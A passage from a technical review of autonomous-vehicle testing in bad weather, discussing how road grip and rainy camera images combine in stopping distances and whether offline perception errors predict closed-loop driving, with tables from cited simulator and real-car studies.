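| Clear image: detects at 80 m | Stops with 53 m to spare | Stops with 24 m to spare |
| Rainy image: detects at 40 m | Stops with 13 m to spare | 16 m too short |

The car passes the image-only test and the grip-only test comfortably. With both changes, it hits the vehicle at about 34 km/h. To stop in time, it would have needed to slow to about 50 km/h before it detected anything.

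Whether the car stops in time depends on how slippery the road is. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association puts the sliding friction coefficient of wet paved roads between 0.3 and 0.9, and cites experiments that found about 0.6 in rain. At 0.6, the car needs 32 metres to stop and avoids the crash. The survey *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) gives 0.4 for rainy roads, at which the car needs 44 metres and crashes. The car crashes if the coefficient is below about 0.45, so the example describes a slippery wet road rather than a typical one.

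It also assumes that the car brakes as hard as it can. A driver-assistance system that never brakes harder than 3 m/s² needs about 55 metres to stop from 60 km/h on a dry road, and hardly any more at a friction coefficient of 0.3. It would already fail the image-only test, and reducing the grip would add almost nothing. Combined testing matters most for systems that can brake hard, such as automatic emergency braking.

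A limit on braking may also explain some odd figures in *Investigating Value of Curriculum Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2021), a study that trained driving software in simulated weather. Its simulated car took 80.5 metres to brake from 80 km/h at a friction coefficient of 0.8, and 84.1 metres at 0.4. By the formula, halving the friction should double the distance, from 31 to 63 metres. But a car that takes 80.5 metres is slowing at only about 3 m/s², so it probably had grip to spare on the dry road.

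### What else comes with the rain

Spray depends on traffic as well as rain. A lorry throws up more water when it drives faster, and a car that follows it closely spends longer in the spray. If poor perception makes the car follow too closely, the spray may make its perception worse. A rain setting that looks the same at every following distance leaves out this feedback.

CARLA's wind doesn't push the car sideways as a real crosswind does, so a simulated storm tests whether the software can find the lane but not whether it can keep the car there. On a real road, the car may drift while the lane lines are hard to see, and the software has to detect the drift before it can correct it.

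Other drivers also behave differently in bad weather. *SceneFactory* (2026), which describes a driving simulator with weather-dependent grip, cites a study of American driving records in which rain made drivers 23 to 29 per cent more likely to slow down. A test that keeps the lead vehicle at 30 mph in all weather may therefore be harder than real traffic, since slower traffic needs less room to stop. But real drivers also sometimes brake suddenly when they can't see far ahead, which may make the test easier than real traffic in that respect.

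Using a single friction value for the whole road is a simplification. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) points out that an emergency stop depends on the surface under each tyre, not the average over a kilometre. In the same rain, the vehicle in front may brake on a dry patch and stop unusually fast, while the car behind crosses standing water and stops unusually slowly.

### Experiments that change sight and grip

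In *VLM-CASE*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) varied friction and visibility across 66 CARLA scenarios and ran each three times. In one group, the car drove alone on dry, wet and snowy roads, with friction coefficients of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. In another, it followed a vehicle moving at a steady speed in clear air, fog or darkness. The last group combined poor grip with rain or darkness, and the lead vehicle braked hard to a stop.

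The team compared several controllers. A basic one had no special safety limits. Another had limits that always assumed a dry road and a clear view. A third adjusted its limits to the road surface and visibility, which a vision-language model judged from the camera image every two seconds. The table gives the percentage of successful runs.

| Scenario | Basic | Fixed limits | Adaptive limits |
|---|---|---|---|
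| Wet road, no lead vehicle | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Snow, no lead vehicle | 33 | 33 | 100 |
| Fog or darkness, steady lead vehicle | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Dry road in daylight, lead vehicle brakes hard | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Wet road, rain at night, lead vehicle brakes hard | 50 | 94 | 100 |
| Snow on a clear night, lead vehicle brakes hard | 6 | 50 | 100 |

The basic controller never failed on a wet road alone or in poor visibility alone, but it failed in half the runs that combined them. This result supports combined testing less than it appears to, because the lead vehicle braked hard only in the combined runs. Separating the effect of hard braking from that of the combined conditions would require runs with hard braking on a wet road in clear daylight and on a dry road in night-time rain, and there were none.

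The basic controller failed in rain because of poor grip and hard braking. The rainy image couldn't have caused these failures, because the controllers received the gap to the lead vehicle as a measured value. Only the model that judged the conditions used the camera, and the basic controller didn't use that model.

Yang and colleagues also tried adapting the limits to friction alone and to visibility alone. On snow, adapting to friction raised the success rate from 50 to 100 per cent, and adapting to visibility made no difference. In rain at night, adapting to visibility gave 100 per cent and adapting to friction gave 94. They conclude that the two adaptations complement each other, but 94 per cent is 17 successes in 18 runs, so the advantage of adapting to visibility in rain at night is a difference of one failed run.

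Their explanation of that failure is still useful. A tyre has a limited amount of grip, which braking and steering have to share:

√(braking² + cornering²) ≤ μg

Here both terms are accelerations. A car that follows too closely has to brake hard when the vehicle ahead stops, which leaves less grip for steering. A car with a wider gap could brake gently and keep its heading. Late detection should have the same effect as a short gap, so poor perception can cause a skid that neither a straight-line braking test nor an image test would reveal.

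In *Speed control methods for autonomous vehicles*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Guo (2025) measured perception and braking separately and then compared them. Guo placed a red car at 5-metre intervals along straight roads in CARLA, up to 120 metres from a camera, and recorded how far away a detector could recognise it in different weather. For a detector trained on the same simulated towns, this distance fell from 65 metres in light rain to 45 metres in heavy rain. Guo then used another simulator to measure braking distances on dry, rainy, snowy and icy roads, with friction coefficients of 0.60, 0.40, 0.28 and 0.18 respectively.

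These detection distances can replace the invented ones in the stopping formula. With a delay of 0.5 seconds, the highest speeds at which a car could stop in time are:

| | Friction 0.60 | Friction 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Detects at 65 m | 90 km/h | 75 km/h |
| Detects at 45 m | 73 km/h | 61 km/h |

A car travelling at 70 km/h passes with either change alone but fails with both. The pattern therefore appears without extreme values, though the detection distances are averages from simulated images. CARLA can't render snow or ice, so the thesis uses the detection distances for rain instead. Light fog slightly improved detection in some tests, and Guo suspects this may be a peculiarity of the simulator.

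Simulations of real crashes also suggest that grip and detection limit each other. *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations* (2025) simulated 925 crashes with an automatic braking system. The system avoided 36.4 per cent of them when it wasn't given the friction coefficient and 62.3 per cent when it was. For the second figure, the researchers had also removed one of the conditions for triggering the brakes, so the friction data may account for only part of the gain. Late detection then caused a larger share of the remaining crashes. A system given data that the road is slippery tries to brake earlier, which it can do only if it has already detected the hazard.

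*Development and Simulation-based Testing of a 5G-Connected Intersection AEB System* (2021) shows the size of this effect in a test that changed only grip. When the friction coefficient fell to 0.4, the car had to start braking 44 metres before the expected collision point instead of 34. It avoided the collision because it knew the friction in advance. A camera that first detected the other vehicle at 40 metres would have done so early enough in the original test, but too late on the slippery road.

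*Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) tested a car at intersections in the CARLA simulator with friction settings from 0.1 to 1, and the car failed about as often at high settings as at low ones. Most failures may have had other causes, such as poor decisions about right of way, or the car may have driven too slowly to need much grip. Testing weather and grip together is therefore worth the effort only in situations where the car uses nearly all its grip.

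### The Japanese limits on grip

The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association says an automated vehicle must handle roads with a friction coefficient of at least 0.3, measured with locked wheels. It expects a motorway with a design speed of 100 km/h to stay at or above this limit in rain of up to about 20 millimetres per hour. In heavier rain, the tyres may ride up on the water and lose most of their grip. Icy or snowy roads usually have a coefficient of 0.2 or lower, so they fall outside the requirement.

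Another rule depends on how much of the available grip the car uses. Normal driving uses up to 30 per cent and emergency manoeuvres up to 75 per cent. Up to 75 per cent, the vehicle must remain stable and in its lane. Above that, the association considers loss of control hard to prevent, and the vehicle must instead slow down and limit the harm.

On a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.75, the 75 per cent rule leaves 0.56 g for all manoeuvres and disturbances. A motorway curve at the design speed takes 0.11 g, so 0.45 g remains. On a wet road with a coefficient of 0.3, only about 0.12 g remains after the same curve. A crosswind or a bump that a car would easily withstand on a dry road can use up this reserve.

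Under the 75 per cent rule, the car in the first example would take about 71 metres to stop on the wet road, instead of 56. It would still pass the grip-only test, but with 9 metres to spare instead of 24.

For this reason, the framework requires engineers to test handling disturbances in combination, such as a wet curve in a crosswind. On motorways, the vehicle must remain stable in crosswinds of up to 10 metres per second, above which the Japanese authorities restrict speed. On ordinary roads, where cars drive more slowly, the limit is about 20 metres per second. If a vehicle becomes unstable within these limits, for instance at 5 metres per second, its manufacturer must exclude those conditions from the system's permitted operating conditions.

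The framework also requires the vehicle to avoid collisions when engineers add disturbances to a traffic situation, "such as perception disturbances or vehicle-dynamics disturbances". The wording leaves unclear whether they must add both kinds at once. An engineer could use rainy images to test how the vehicle responds to a car cutting in ahead, then repeat the test on a slippery road, without ever combining the two. Combined testing would close this gap, at least for rain and snow, which cause both disturbances in real life.

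### Grip as a second setting

Supporters of image-only tests can accept all this and still keep the image and the grip separate. They can add friction as a second factor and run all four combinations, as in the first table. The runs with one change show the effect of the image or the grip alone, and the run with both shows whether the effects add up. For any measured result, the interaction is

interaction = both − image only − grip only + neither

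In the first example, the spare distances give −16 − 13 − 24 + 53 = 0, so there is no interaction in metres. The rainy image reduces the spare distance by 40 metres and the wet road reduces it by 29, whether or not the other is present. A tester who had recorded the distances, rather than only passes and failures, could have predicted the crash from the other three runs.

This weakens the case for combined testing on straight roads, but not on curves. A car entering a flat curve with a radius of 120 metres at 60 km/h needs about 0.24 g to corner. With a friction coefficient of 0.75, it can still brake at 0.71 g, almost as hard as on a straight road. With a coefficient of 0.3, it can brake at only about 0.19 g at first, compared with 0.3 g on a straight road. If the rainy image also makes the car detect the hazard late, it has to brake hard with little grip left. Adding the separate effects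 of the image and the grip may then no longer predict the result, so the tester has to run the combination.

Real wet tracks change the camera image and the grip together, as in the closed-track runs with five vehicles in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Field Test of Automated Vehicles in Adverse Weather* (2022). The artificial rain at CARISSMA, a German test facility, reaches about 104 millimetres per hour, according to *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026), which is about five times the Japanese rainfall limit for safe grip at 100 km/h. A track operator can wet the road and then turn off the rain to test poor grip with a clear view. Rain falling over a dry road is much harder to arrange on a track but easy to simulate.

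In CARLA, testers can use friction triggers, which are invisible boxes that change the grip of any wheel inside them. A script can add a box during a run, so a dry road can become slippery halfway round a bend. CARLA measures the sides of these boxes in centimetres but their positions in metres. A tester who enters 50 for a 50-metre stretch of wet road will get a patch 50 centimetres long, and the car may cross it without any visible effect.

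The friction settings also need checking. The example in CARLA's *How to control vehicle physics* gives the four tyres of one car values from 1.0 to 4.5, while real dry roads seldom exceed 1. A setting of 0.3 therefore may not produce a friction coefficient of 0.3. The tester can find the actual coefficient, v²/(2gd), by braking as hard as possible from a known speed *v* and measuring the distance *d* the car travels after the brakes take effect. From 60 km/h, a braking distance of 47 metres means a coefficient of about 0.3, and 19 metres means about 0.75.

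Friction triggers work only when CARLA's own physics moves the car. They would have had no effect in the rollers experiment, because Beck and colleagues moved the RAV4's virtual counterpart with equations that contain no friction. To include grip, the researchers would have had to limit how quickly the virtual car could slow down and turn, and then the real wheels and the virtual car would sometimes have moved at different speeds.

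Choosing realistic pairs of rain and friction is harder than changing the settings. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *muSync-GS*, derive both from the rainfall rate. They estimate the depth *h* of the water on the road, which determines how wet the road looks and how much grip it has:

μ = μ(dry) · [r + (1 − r) · exp(−h / h₀)]

Here *r* is the friction on a flooded road divided by the friction on a dry one, and *h*₀ sets how quickly grip falls as the water gets deeper. Their system then edits a recorded drive so that the car slows down as it would on that surface and the camera tilts as the nose dips. In five weather cases, its stopping distances differed from those of CarSim, an established vehicle simulator, by 14 centimetres on average. This doesn't show that the distances match those on a real wet road, and the team didn't test any perception software on the videos.

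Using one rainfall setting to control both the camera image and the road grip keeps them consistent, but it can't separate their effects. A better test uses the rainfall rate to choose a realistic image and grip level, runs them together, and then runs the rainy image with dry-road grip and the wet-road grip with a clear image.

In closed-loop tests of rain, snow and ice, testers should vary the road grip along with the weather, unless the car brakes and corners so gently that even the slippery road provides more than enough grip. They don't need to vary grip in tests of darkness, low sun or fog on a dry road, in fixed-path replays, or in tests on stored images.

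## Whether perception errors predict what the car does

People who test perception on stored images assume that a system with smaller errors will drive more safely. If they are right, a few thousand images can replace most test driving. Critics reply that the same error may be harmless in one drive and cause a crash in another, depending on the controller, the brakes and the images that follow.

### The same distance error with different brakes

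An invented example shows how much can depend on the brakes. Suppose a controller keeps recalculating how hard to brake so that the car will stop at a chosen gap behind a stationary vehicle:

a = v² / (2(r·d − g))

Here *a* is the braking rate, *v* the speed, *d* the true distance, *r* the detection ratio and *g* the intended gap. If the brakes respond instantly and have no limit, the car stops when the estimated distance *r·d* equals *g*, so the true gap is *g/r*. With an intended gap of 4 metres and a 20 per cent overestimate of distance, the car stops at 3.3 metres, only 70 centimetres closer than intended. The difference is small because the controller keeps correcting itself as the car approaches, and 20 per cent of a short distance is small.

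But the overestimate also delays the hard braking. Solving the equation for a constant *r* gives a braking rate proportional to (r·d − g) raised to the power (1/r − 1). When *r* is 1, the exponent is zero and the braking stays constant. When *r* is 1.2, the exponent is −1/6, so the required braking keeps rising as the car approaches its stopping point. A car that starts braking from 30 mph at 40 metres should brake at 2.5 m/s² throughout. With *r* at 1.2, it starts at 2.0 m/s², reaches 3.4 at 5 metres, and needs 5.0 at 3.5 metres.

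Real brakes respond late, and driver-assistance software often limits how hard they can act. The table shows where the car stops.

| Brakes | Accurate estimate | 20% overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Instant, no limit | 4.0 m short | 3.3 m short |
| Limit of 3 m/s² | 4.0 m short | 2.6 m short |
| Limit of 3 m/s², no braking for the first half-second | 3.3 m short | 1.3 m short |
| Limit of 2.3 m/s² | 0.9 m short | Hits the vehicle at about 2.5 mph |

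The effect of a perception error depends as much on the controller as on the brakes. A car that waits until it estimates the gap at 50 metres and then brakes at a fixed rate would start braking more than 8 metres too late with the same 20 per cent error. These cars would get the same perception score because their perception is identical.

Speed also affects the outcome. Abdullah's master's thesis at the Politecnico di Torino, *Safety evaluation of critical maneuvers in simulated road traffic scenarios* (2026), tested five sets of driver-assistance functions in CARLA under six combinations of weather and light. Adaptive cruise control with lane centring led to six collisions, which Abdullah attributes to the car driving faster than its sensors could support in poor conditions. The full set of functions, which included a speed limit of 80 km/h, had no collisions. It also differed in other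 ways, so the speed limit may not fully explain the result.

### How a small lane error grows

Steering errors can build up in a way that doesn't show up in stored images. Suppose a shadow makes the software place the middle of the lane 10 centimetres too far left. The car moves left, and its camera takes the next image from a slightly different position. If the error is still 10 centimetres there, the car settles 10 centimetres left of centre.

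But the error may be larger from the new position. The shadow may line up better with the real lane line when the car is further left, or the network may have seen few training images from so far off centre. If so, the software places the middle of the lane even further left, the car follows, and after a few seconds its wheels cross the line. A recording from the middle of the lane shows the same steady 10-centimetre error for both systems, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Fixed-trajectory replay has the same limitation because the virtual car never leaves its path.

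Errors that change direction from frame to frame usually do less harm than errors that stay in one direction. A car takes time to respond to its steering, so a small error to the left followed by one to the right may cause only a slight wobble. Two systems can therefore have the same average error and drive very differently.

### Steering errors and driving success

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) tested how well a driving model's errors on recorded images predict how it drives. They trained 45 neural networks to turn a camera image and an instruction, such as "turn left at the next intersection", into a steering angle. The networks differed in depth, training method and amount of training data (0.2 to 80 hours). An automatic expert controlled the throttle and brakes.

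For each network, the team measured the steering error on recordings and the share of 25 trips that it completed in CARLA. They repeated this at several stages of training and compared the two results for the half with the smallest steering errors. The strength of the correlation depended on the recordings:

| Recorded images | Correlation between steering error and success, ignoring the sign |
|---|---|
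| Forward camera, normal driving | 0.39 |
| Forward camera, with the driver sometimes pushed off course | 0.54 |
| Forward camera and two cameras facing 30 degrees left and right | 0.77 |

A correlation of 0.39 accounts for about 15 per cent of the variation in success, and one of 0.77 for about 59 per cent. The additional images probably helped because they resemble what a car's cameras record after it has begun to make driving errors. A tester who has only stored images can therefore improve the test by including some taken away from the normal path.

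Changing the error measure also raised the correlation. With the ordinary forward-camera recordings, replacing the squared steering error with the absolute error raised it from 0.39 to 0.61, and counting how often a network confused left, right and straight ahead raised it to 0.65. Giving more weight to errors at high speed, or adding up errors over successive frames, did not improve it further.

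Two of the networks had similar average errors, but one crashed on every trip and the other completed most of them. The network that crashed made a large steering mistake in a turn, which hardly affected its average over the whole recording.

These correlations probably understate the relation somewhat. Leaving out the worse half of the networks narrows the range of errors, which usually weakens a correlation. A success rate from 25 trips is also imprecise, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way for a network that completes half of them. Even two of the driving scores, the average distance between infractions and the average share of the route completed, had a correlation of only 0.44 with each other.

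Codevilla and colleagues varied the weather but didn't isolate its effect. They trained the networks in four conditions, including heavy rain at noon, and measured the correlations above in a new town in light rain at sunset. Since the town and the weather changed together, the results don't show whether steering errors caused by rain are better or worse predictors than other steering errors.

Later work supports this conclusion. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, cite studies by Haq and colleagues (2020 and 2021) and by Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023) as evidence that offline tests are inadequate for finding failures of the whole system. Stocco co-wrote both the 2023 study and the 2025 paper, so the two papers aren't entirely independent.

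### Scores that check for collisions

Newer open-loop tests measure more than the distance between a planned path and a human driver's path. NAVSIM, a benchmark built on real recordings, asks a system for a four-second plan and checks whether the plan would hit anything or leave the road. Its score is

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

NC measures whether the car avoids collisions that would be its fault, and DAC measures whether it stays in the drivable area. TTC measures whether it keeps a safe time to collision, C measures comfort, and EP measures progress along the route. The other terms are multiplied by NC and DAC, so a plan that causes a serious collision scores zero however comfortable it is.

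*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results from open-loop tests with results from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test with 220 short routes in CARLA. For seven systems, it reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between the error in the planned path and the driving score, but the ranks in its table give about −0.14. If the error predicted driving well, the correlation would be close to −1, since smaller errors would go with higher scores. With only seven systems, neither figure differs reliably from zero.

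NAVSIM's score predicted the driving score much better. Across eight systems, the rank correlation between the two was 0.90, although with so few systems the 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.98. Progress alone had a correlation of 0.83 and collision avoidance alone only 0.45. Collision avoidance probably predicted less because all eight systems scored at least 97.8 out of 100 on it, so they differed little.

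One system, SafeDrive, had the best results for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping a safe time to collision, but came fifth of eight in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution, which the closed-loop test penalises. They describe how a car that drives slightly too slowly can miss a green light, wait through the red and eventually run out of time. Driving that slowly for only four seconds makes almost no difference to the result.

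Fog could produce the same problem if it makes a system plan shorter, slower paths. Such paths might be sensible, or they might leave the car standing in traffic, and a four-second plan is too short to show which. Wang and colleagues didn't vary the weather, so their correlation of 0.90 may not hold in fog.

### Snow that hardly changes the labels

Lambertenghi and colleagues did include weather among the 32 kinds of image disturbance they applied, each at five strengths, to two kinds of network. They tested SegFormer, which labels every pixel as road, vehicle or another class, on stored images. The other network was based on DAVE-2, a design that turns a camera image directly into driving commands. They tested it in closed loop on ten roads in each of two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car, so each success rate below comes from 50 drives.

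| Disturbance | Pixel-labelling score | Success in Udacity | Success in Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Brightness | 0.66 | 92% | 96% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Frost on the lens | 0.62 | 70% | 94% |
| Fog | 0.56 | 54% | 90% |

The labelling score is the average overlap between the predicted and true areas, where 1 is perfect. Snow reduced the score by only 0.02 but caused 35 failures in 50 drives in Udacity. Fog reduced it five times as much and caused 23 failures.

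The two columns come from different networks doing different jobs, so they are weaker evidence against image tests than they appear. SegFormer may be less affected by snow than the driving network is. Showing that a network's perception errors don't predict its own driving would require measuring the driving network on stored images too.

Snow was nearly harmless in the Donkey Car simulator, which calculates motion from geometry, but not in the Udacity simulator, which models wheel friction. Lambertenghi and colleagues think this difference in vehicle dynamics is the likely reason. If they are right, the car's handling can determine whether a bad image leads to a crash, even when the tester never changes the grip. But they trained a separate network for each simulator, and the scenery also differed, so either could be the cause instead.

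They also used the simulators' own weather instead of image filters. Fog and rain harmed pixel labelling almost equally, lowering its score from 0.66 to 0.37 in fog and 0.39 in rain. But the driving network completed 64 per cent of the roads in clear weather, 42 per cent in rain and 14 per cent in fog. The paper describes 15 roads, but these percentages fit 14, so the gap between rain and fog is four roads. For the darkest setting, the paper reports seven failures and a success rate of 5 per cent. Seven failures on 14 roads would be a 50 per cent success rate, so the 5 is probably a misprint, which inflates the paper's largest reported gain from retraining.

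### The same network on a recording and on the road

A better comparison uses the same network for both tests, and *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* does this with a real car. The researchers trained a DAVE-2-type network to steer a Volkswagen Passat along a street with parked cars and no lane markings. They applied about 40 disturbances to a recording of 3,840 images and measured how much the network's steering changed. They then applied most of the same disturbances to the live camera image while the car drove at 20 km/h.

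Each disturbance had five levels. The team began with the strongest and moved to weaker ones until the car completed the route. These are the results for weather and light:

| Disturbance | Average squared change in steering on the recording | Levels at which the car failed |
|---|---|---|
| Snowflakes | 2.66 | 2 to 5 |
| Sun glare | 1.27 | 3 to 5 |
| Frost | 1.11 | 2 to 5 |
| Raindrops | 0.80 | None |
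| Darkening | 0.56 | 5 |
| Smoke | 0.40 | 5 |
| Lightning | 0.36 | None |
| Snow | 0.21 | None |
| Brightening | 0.07 | None |
| Lower or higher contrast | 0.05 | None |

Across all the camera disturbances, the rank correlation between the change in steering and the failure rate was 0.56, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.46 to 0.64. The researchers conclude that results on the recording are only a limited guide to what happens on the road. For weather and light, however, the recording was a fairly good guide. Assuming the car would have passed the weaker levels that the team skipped, the rank correlation across the ten rows above is about 0.8, with raindrops as the main exception.

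Many of the surprising results came from other disturbances. JPEG compression averaged only 0.35 on the recording but made the car steer too sharply at levels 3 to 5. A filter that drew the outlines of objects over the image averaged 0.65, yet the car completed the route at its highest level.

The paper also reports that the five worst combinations of disturbance and level on the recording had no overlap with the five worst on the road. This means little, because the number of drives allows only about one per combination, so each combination's failure rate was either zero or 100 per cent. About 36 camera combinations tied for worst, so any choice of five among them is arbitrary.

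The road results don't include ordinary fog and rain because the software was too slow to add them. A new image arrived every 33 milliseconds, but adding fog took 288 milliseconds on average and adding rain took 40. In the earlier simulator study, the fog filter ran fast enough on much smaller images. The software behind that study, described in *PerturbationDrive* (2026), can also keep rain, snow and glare consistent from one frame to the next. This matters in a closed loop because a drop that jumps around the image may affect steering differently from one that stays in place.

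Another limitation of the offline measure is that it compares the network's steering on the altered image with its steering on the unaltered image, not with the correct steering, so a disturbance that corrected a mistake would count as harmful.

The same project tested a system with separate perception and planning, though it used laser scanners instead of cameras. On a recording, simulated rain left an average of 91 per cent of the original detections, but the car failed at all three levels of rain. Thinning out the laser points left only 74 per cent, yet the car passed at the highest level of thinning. An average detection rate doesn't show whether detections are steady from moment to moment. During the drives, the researchers noticed vehicles briefly vanishing and reappearing, which could prevent the planner from settling on a path.

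### Why the distance error predicted so much

The correlation of −0.90 between Openpilot's distance errors in replay and the real car's closest approach looks surprisingly strong compared with these results. Several features of that experiment probably contributed to the strong correlation.

The car was driving straight towards one vehicle, so a perception error hardly changed its viewpoint except by bringing it closer sooner, and the images in the replay stayed similar to those in the drive. A steering error moves the car sideways and turns the camera, so the recorded images soon become a poor match. Distance was also the quantity Openpilot's controller used for braking, whereas a pixel-labelling score includes trees and buildings that don't affect steering.

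The software also stayed the same throughout, whereas Codevilla et al. and Wang et al. compared different networks, which may drive very differently even when their errors are similar. Wang et al. cite work in which researchers at the robotaxi company Waymo found a regular relation between open-loop error and closed-loop failures within one family of networks as they added data and computing power. The relation did not hold between families.

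A replay is therefore a reasonable way to rank kinds of weather for one version of a system in one task, if some real drives have confirmed the ranking. It is a much weaker basis for choosing between two manufacturers' systems or for approving a new version whose controller works differently.

Testers can also make a perception score more relevant by measuring how much perception errors change the plan. They give the planner the true positions of all vehicles, then the detected positions, and compare the two plans. If fog hides a car parked on the far side of the road, the plan may not change at all, but if it hides the car ahead, the plan changes substantially. An ordinary score counts either mistake as one missed vehicle. The method needs no driving, but it only covers errors along the recorded path, and its results apply only to that planner or a similar one.

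### When one network plans the path

In many newer systems, called end-to-end systems, one large network turns camera images into a path or driving commands. Simulated weather still affects the car only through the image, so the causal argument for perception-only tests remains valid. But there may be no list of lanes and vehicles to inspect, so if the path changes in fog, the tester may be unable to tell whether the network failed to detect a car or detected it and planned badly.

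Liao and colleagues' benchmark, built from recorded drives, measures the planned path directly. They tested UniAD and VAD, two end-to-end planners that don't use language, and several systems based on vision-language models. The table shows the systems that use only cameras. Each cell gives the average error of the planned path over three seconds, then the share of plans that would hit something.

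| System | Clear | Dark | Snow | Fog | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.66 m, 0.13% | 0.84 m, 0.35% | 1.05 m, 0.69% | 0.81 m, 0.56% | 0.91 m, 0.59% |
| VAD | 0.72 m, 0.22% | 0.77 m, 0.45% | 1.11 m, 0.89% | 0.75 m, 0.30% | 0.81 m, 0.53% |
| DriveVLM | 0.69 m, 0.29% | 0.85 m, 0.50% | 0.86 m, 0.49% | 0.81 m, 0.44% | 0.77 m, 0.46% |
| OpenEMMA | 0.95 m, 0.58% | 1.09 m, 0.55% | 1.10 m, 0.58% | 1.08 m, 0.57% | 1.09 m, 0.57% |
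| RoboDriveVLM, cameras only | 0.43 m, 0.18% | 0.65 m, 0.31% | 0.49 m, 0.21% | 0.62 m, 0.29% | 0.52 m, 0.21% |

Even in tests that involve no driving, the path error doesn't reliably predict the collision rate. UniAD's path was slightly less accurate in darkness than in fog, but its plans led to collisions more often in fog. A plan that is half a metre wrong is harmless on an empty road but may cause a collision beside a parked lorry.

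The collision rates also rest on few cases. UniAD's rate rises more than fivefold, from 0.13 per cent in clear weather to 0.69 per cent in snow, but out of 5,689 frames that is an increase from about 7 to about 39. Neighbouring frames often show the same situation, so a handful of difficult scenes could account for much of the increase. The paper's most dramatic figure, a ninefold rise for UniAD, comes from motion blur, although the text attributes it to extreme weather.

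Liao and colleagues conclude that the language-based systems are more robust to bad images. In snow, UniAD's path error rose by 59 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for the team's own camera-only system. But some of these systems also receive data on the car's recent motion, which bad images don't affect, and a system that mostly continues that motion will look robust in any weather. In the team's versions, DriveVLM gets the car's path over the past two seconds, and OpenEMMA gets five seconds of speed and curvature.

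On this data, the camera images may well have little influence on the planned path. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a simple network given only the car's speed and acceleration, and no images, matched the best open-loop results on the same collection of drives. OpenEMMA's path error stayed between 1.08 and 1.10 metres in all four bad conditions, as one would expect if the images had little influence. It also had the highest collision rate in clear weather, so its stability is not a strong reason to prefer it.

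Testers can check whether a system's planned path depends on its camera images by replacing every image with a black one. If the path hardly changes, a fog test reveals little about how the system sees in fog. The same check is useful for models that answer questions about a scene. DriveBench, an earlier benchmark that Liao and colleagues mention, disturbed the images used with such questions. A model might correctly guess that the car should slow down near a junction because most cars do, and a plausible answer to a black image would show that it was guessing.

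Language-based systems can also fail to return a usable path. Ordinary path scores leave out those frames, which makes an unreliable system look better. Liao and colleagues therefore multiply the relative error by 1 plus the share of invalid outputs, so the score gets 50 per cent worse if half the outputs are invalid. This is better than ignoring the failures, but a car that receives no path for three seconds may be in more danger than the penalty reflects.

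Adding other sensors didn't solve the problem in darkness. The full version of RoboDriveVLM uses laser scanning and radar as well as cameras, and the team left the laser data unaltered in the dark scenes because darkness doesn't affect it. The system's path error still rose from 0.39 to 0.57 metres, more than in snow, fog or rain, where the team had degraded the laser data too. The system apparently relied on its cameras even when the laser data was better.

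Newer planners show a similar pattern. In *GraphWorld* (2026), the planner's average collision rate rose from 0.08 per cent on clean images to 0.16 or 0.17 per cent in snow, rain and fog. SparseDrive, an older planner, had rates of 0.30 to 0.36 per cent in the same weather. These results are also open-loop, so neither planner had to recover from its own mistakes.

*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) offers another reason to doubt path error as a measure of safety, because its method improved path accuracy and collision rates to different degrees. The method adjusts a planner's network during use, without labelled examples, so that it handles unfamiliar images better. Across six planners in the strongest fog, it recovered 57.6 per cent of the lost path accuracy but removed only 23.3 per cent of the increase in collisions. When brightness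 changed, it recovered 24.7 per cent of the lost path accuracy and removed 32.2 per cent of the increase in collisions.

Closed-loop evidence on weather is much scarcer for these planners. The Passat experiment is one of the few recent examples, and its network is far simpler than UniAD or a vision-language model. LMDrive, which uses a vision-language model, failed most of its runs in LanEvil++'s misleading scenes, but those scenes included road damage and traffic as well as shadows and reflections.

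Simulators built from real recordings could help fill this gap. *CriticalScenes* (2026) describes one called NeuroNCAP, which reconstructs recorded streets so that a planner's decisions change what its cameras see next. A tester could run both drives and replays on the same reconstructed street, in clear weather and in fog, and compare the planned paths instead of distance estimates.

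## Whether artificial weather predicts performance in real weather

A planner that handles simulated fog on a reconstructed street may still fail in real fog, because the simulated images may leave out whatever makes real fog difficult. To find out, a tester has to run the same software in both kinds of fog and compare the results.

Comparing results in artificial and real weather can mislead if the images also differ in location or camera. Suppose a detector finds 90 per cent of the vehicles in clear images from one city, 70 per cent after a filter adds fog to those images, and 60 per cent in real fog in another city. The second city may have narrower streets, or its images may come from a different camera, so the detector might find only 80 per cent of the vehicles there even in clear air. Real fog would then lower the detection rate by 20 points, the same as the filter, although the rate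 in real fog is 10 points lower.

A fair comparison of artificial and real weather uses the same streets, camera and software throughout, and includes a clear-weather result. The artificial weather also has to be about as severe as the real weather. Even an excellent filter will look too mild if the tester compares its thinnest fog with real fog that cuts visibility to 50 metres. Traffic is the hardest part to match, because cars and pedestrians won't be in the same places on a sunny day and a foggy one. Matching every object is practical only on a closed track.

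### The size of the loss and the order of the models

Artificial weather can predict how much performance a network will lose in real weather, or which of several networks will do best there. A filter can predict one accurately but not the other, as in these invented scores.

| Network | Clear air | Real fog | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 50 | 70 | 40 |
| 2 | 78 | 45 | 65 | 45 |
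| 3 | 76 | 40 | 60 | 50 |

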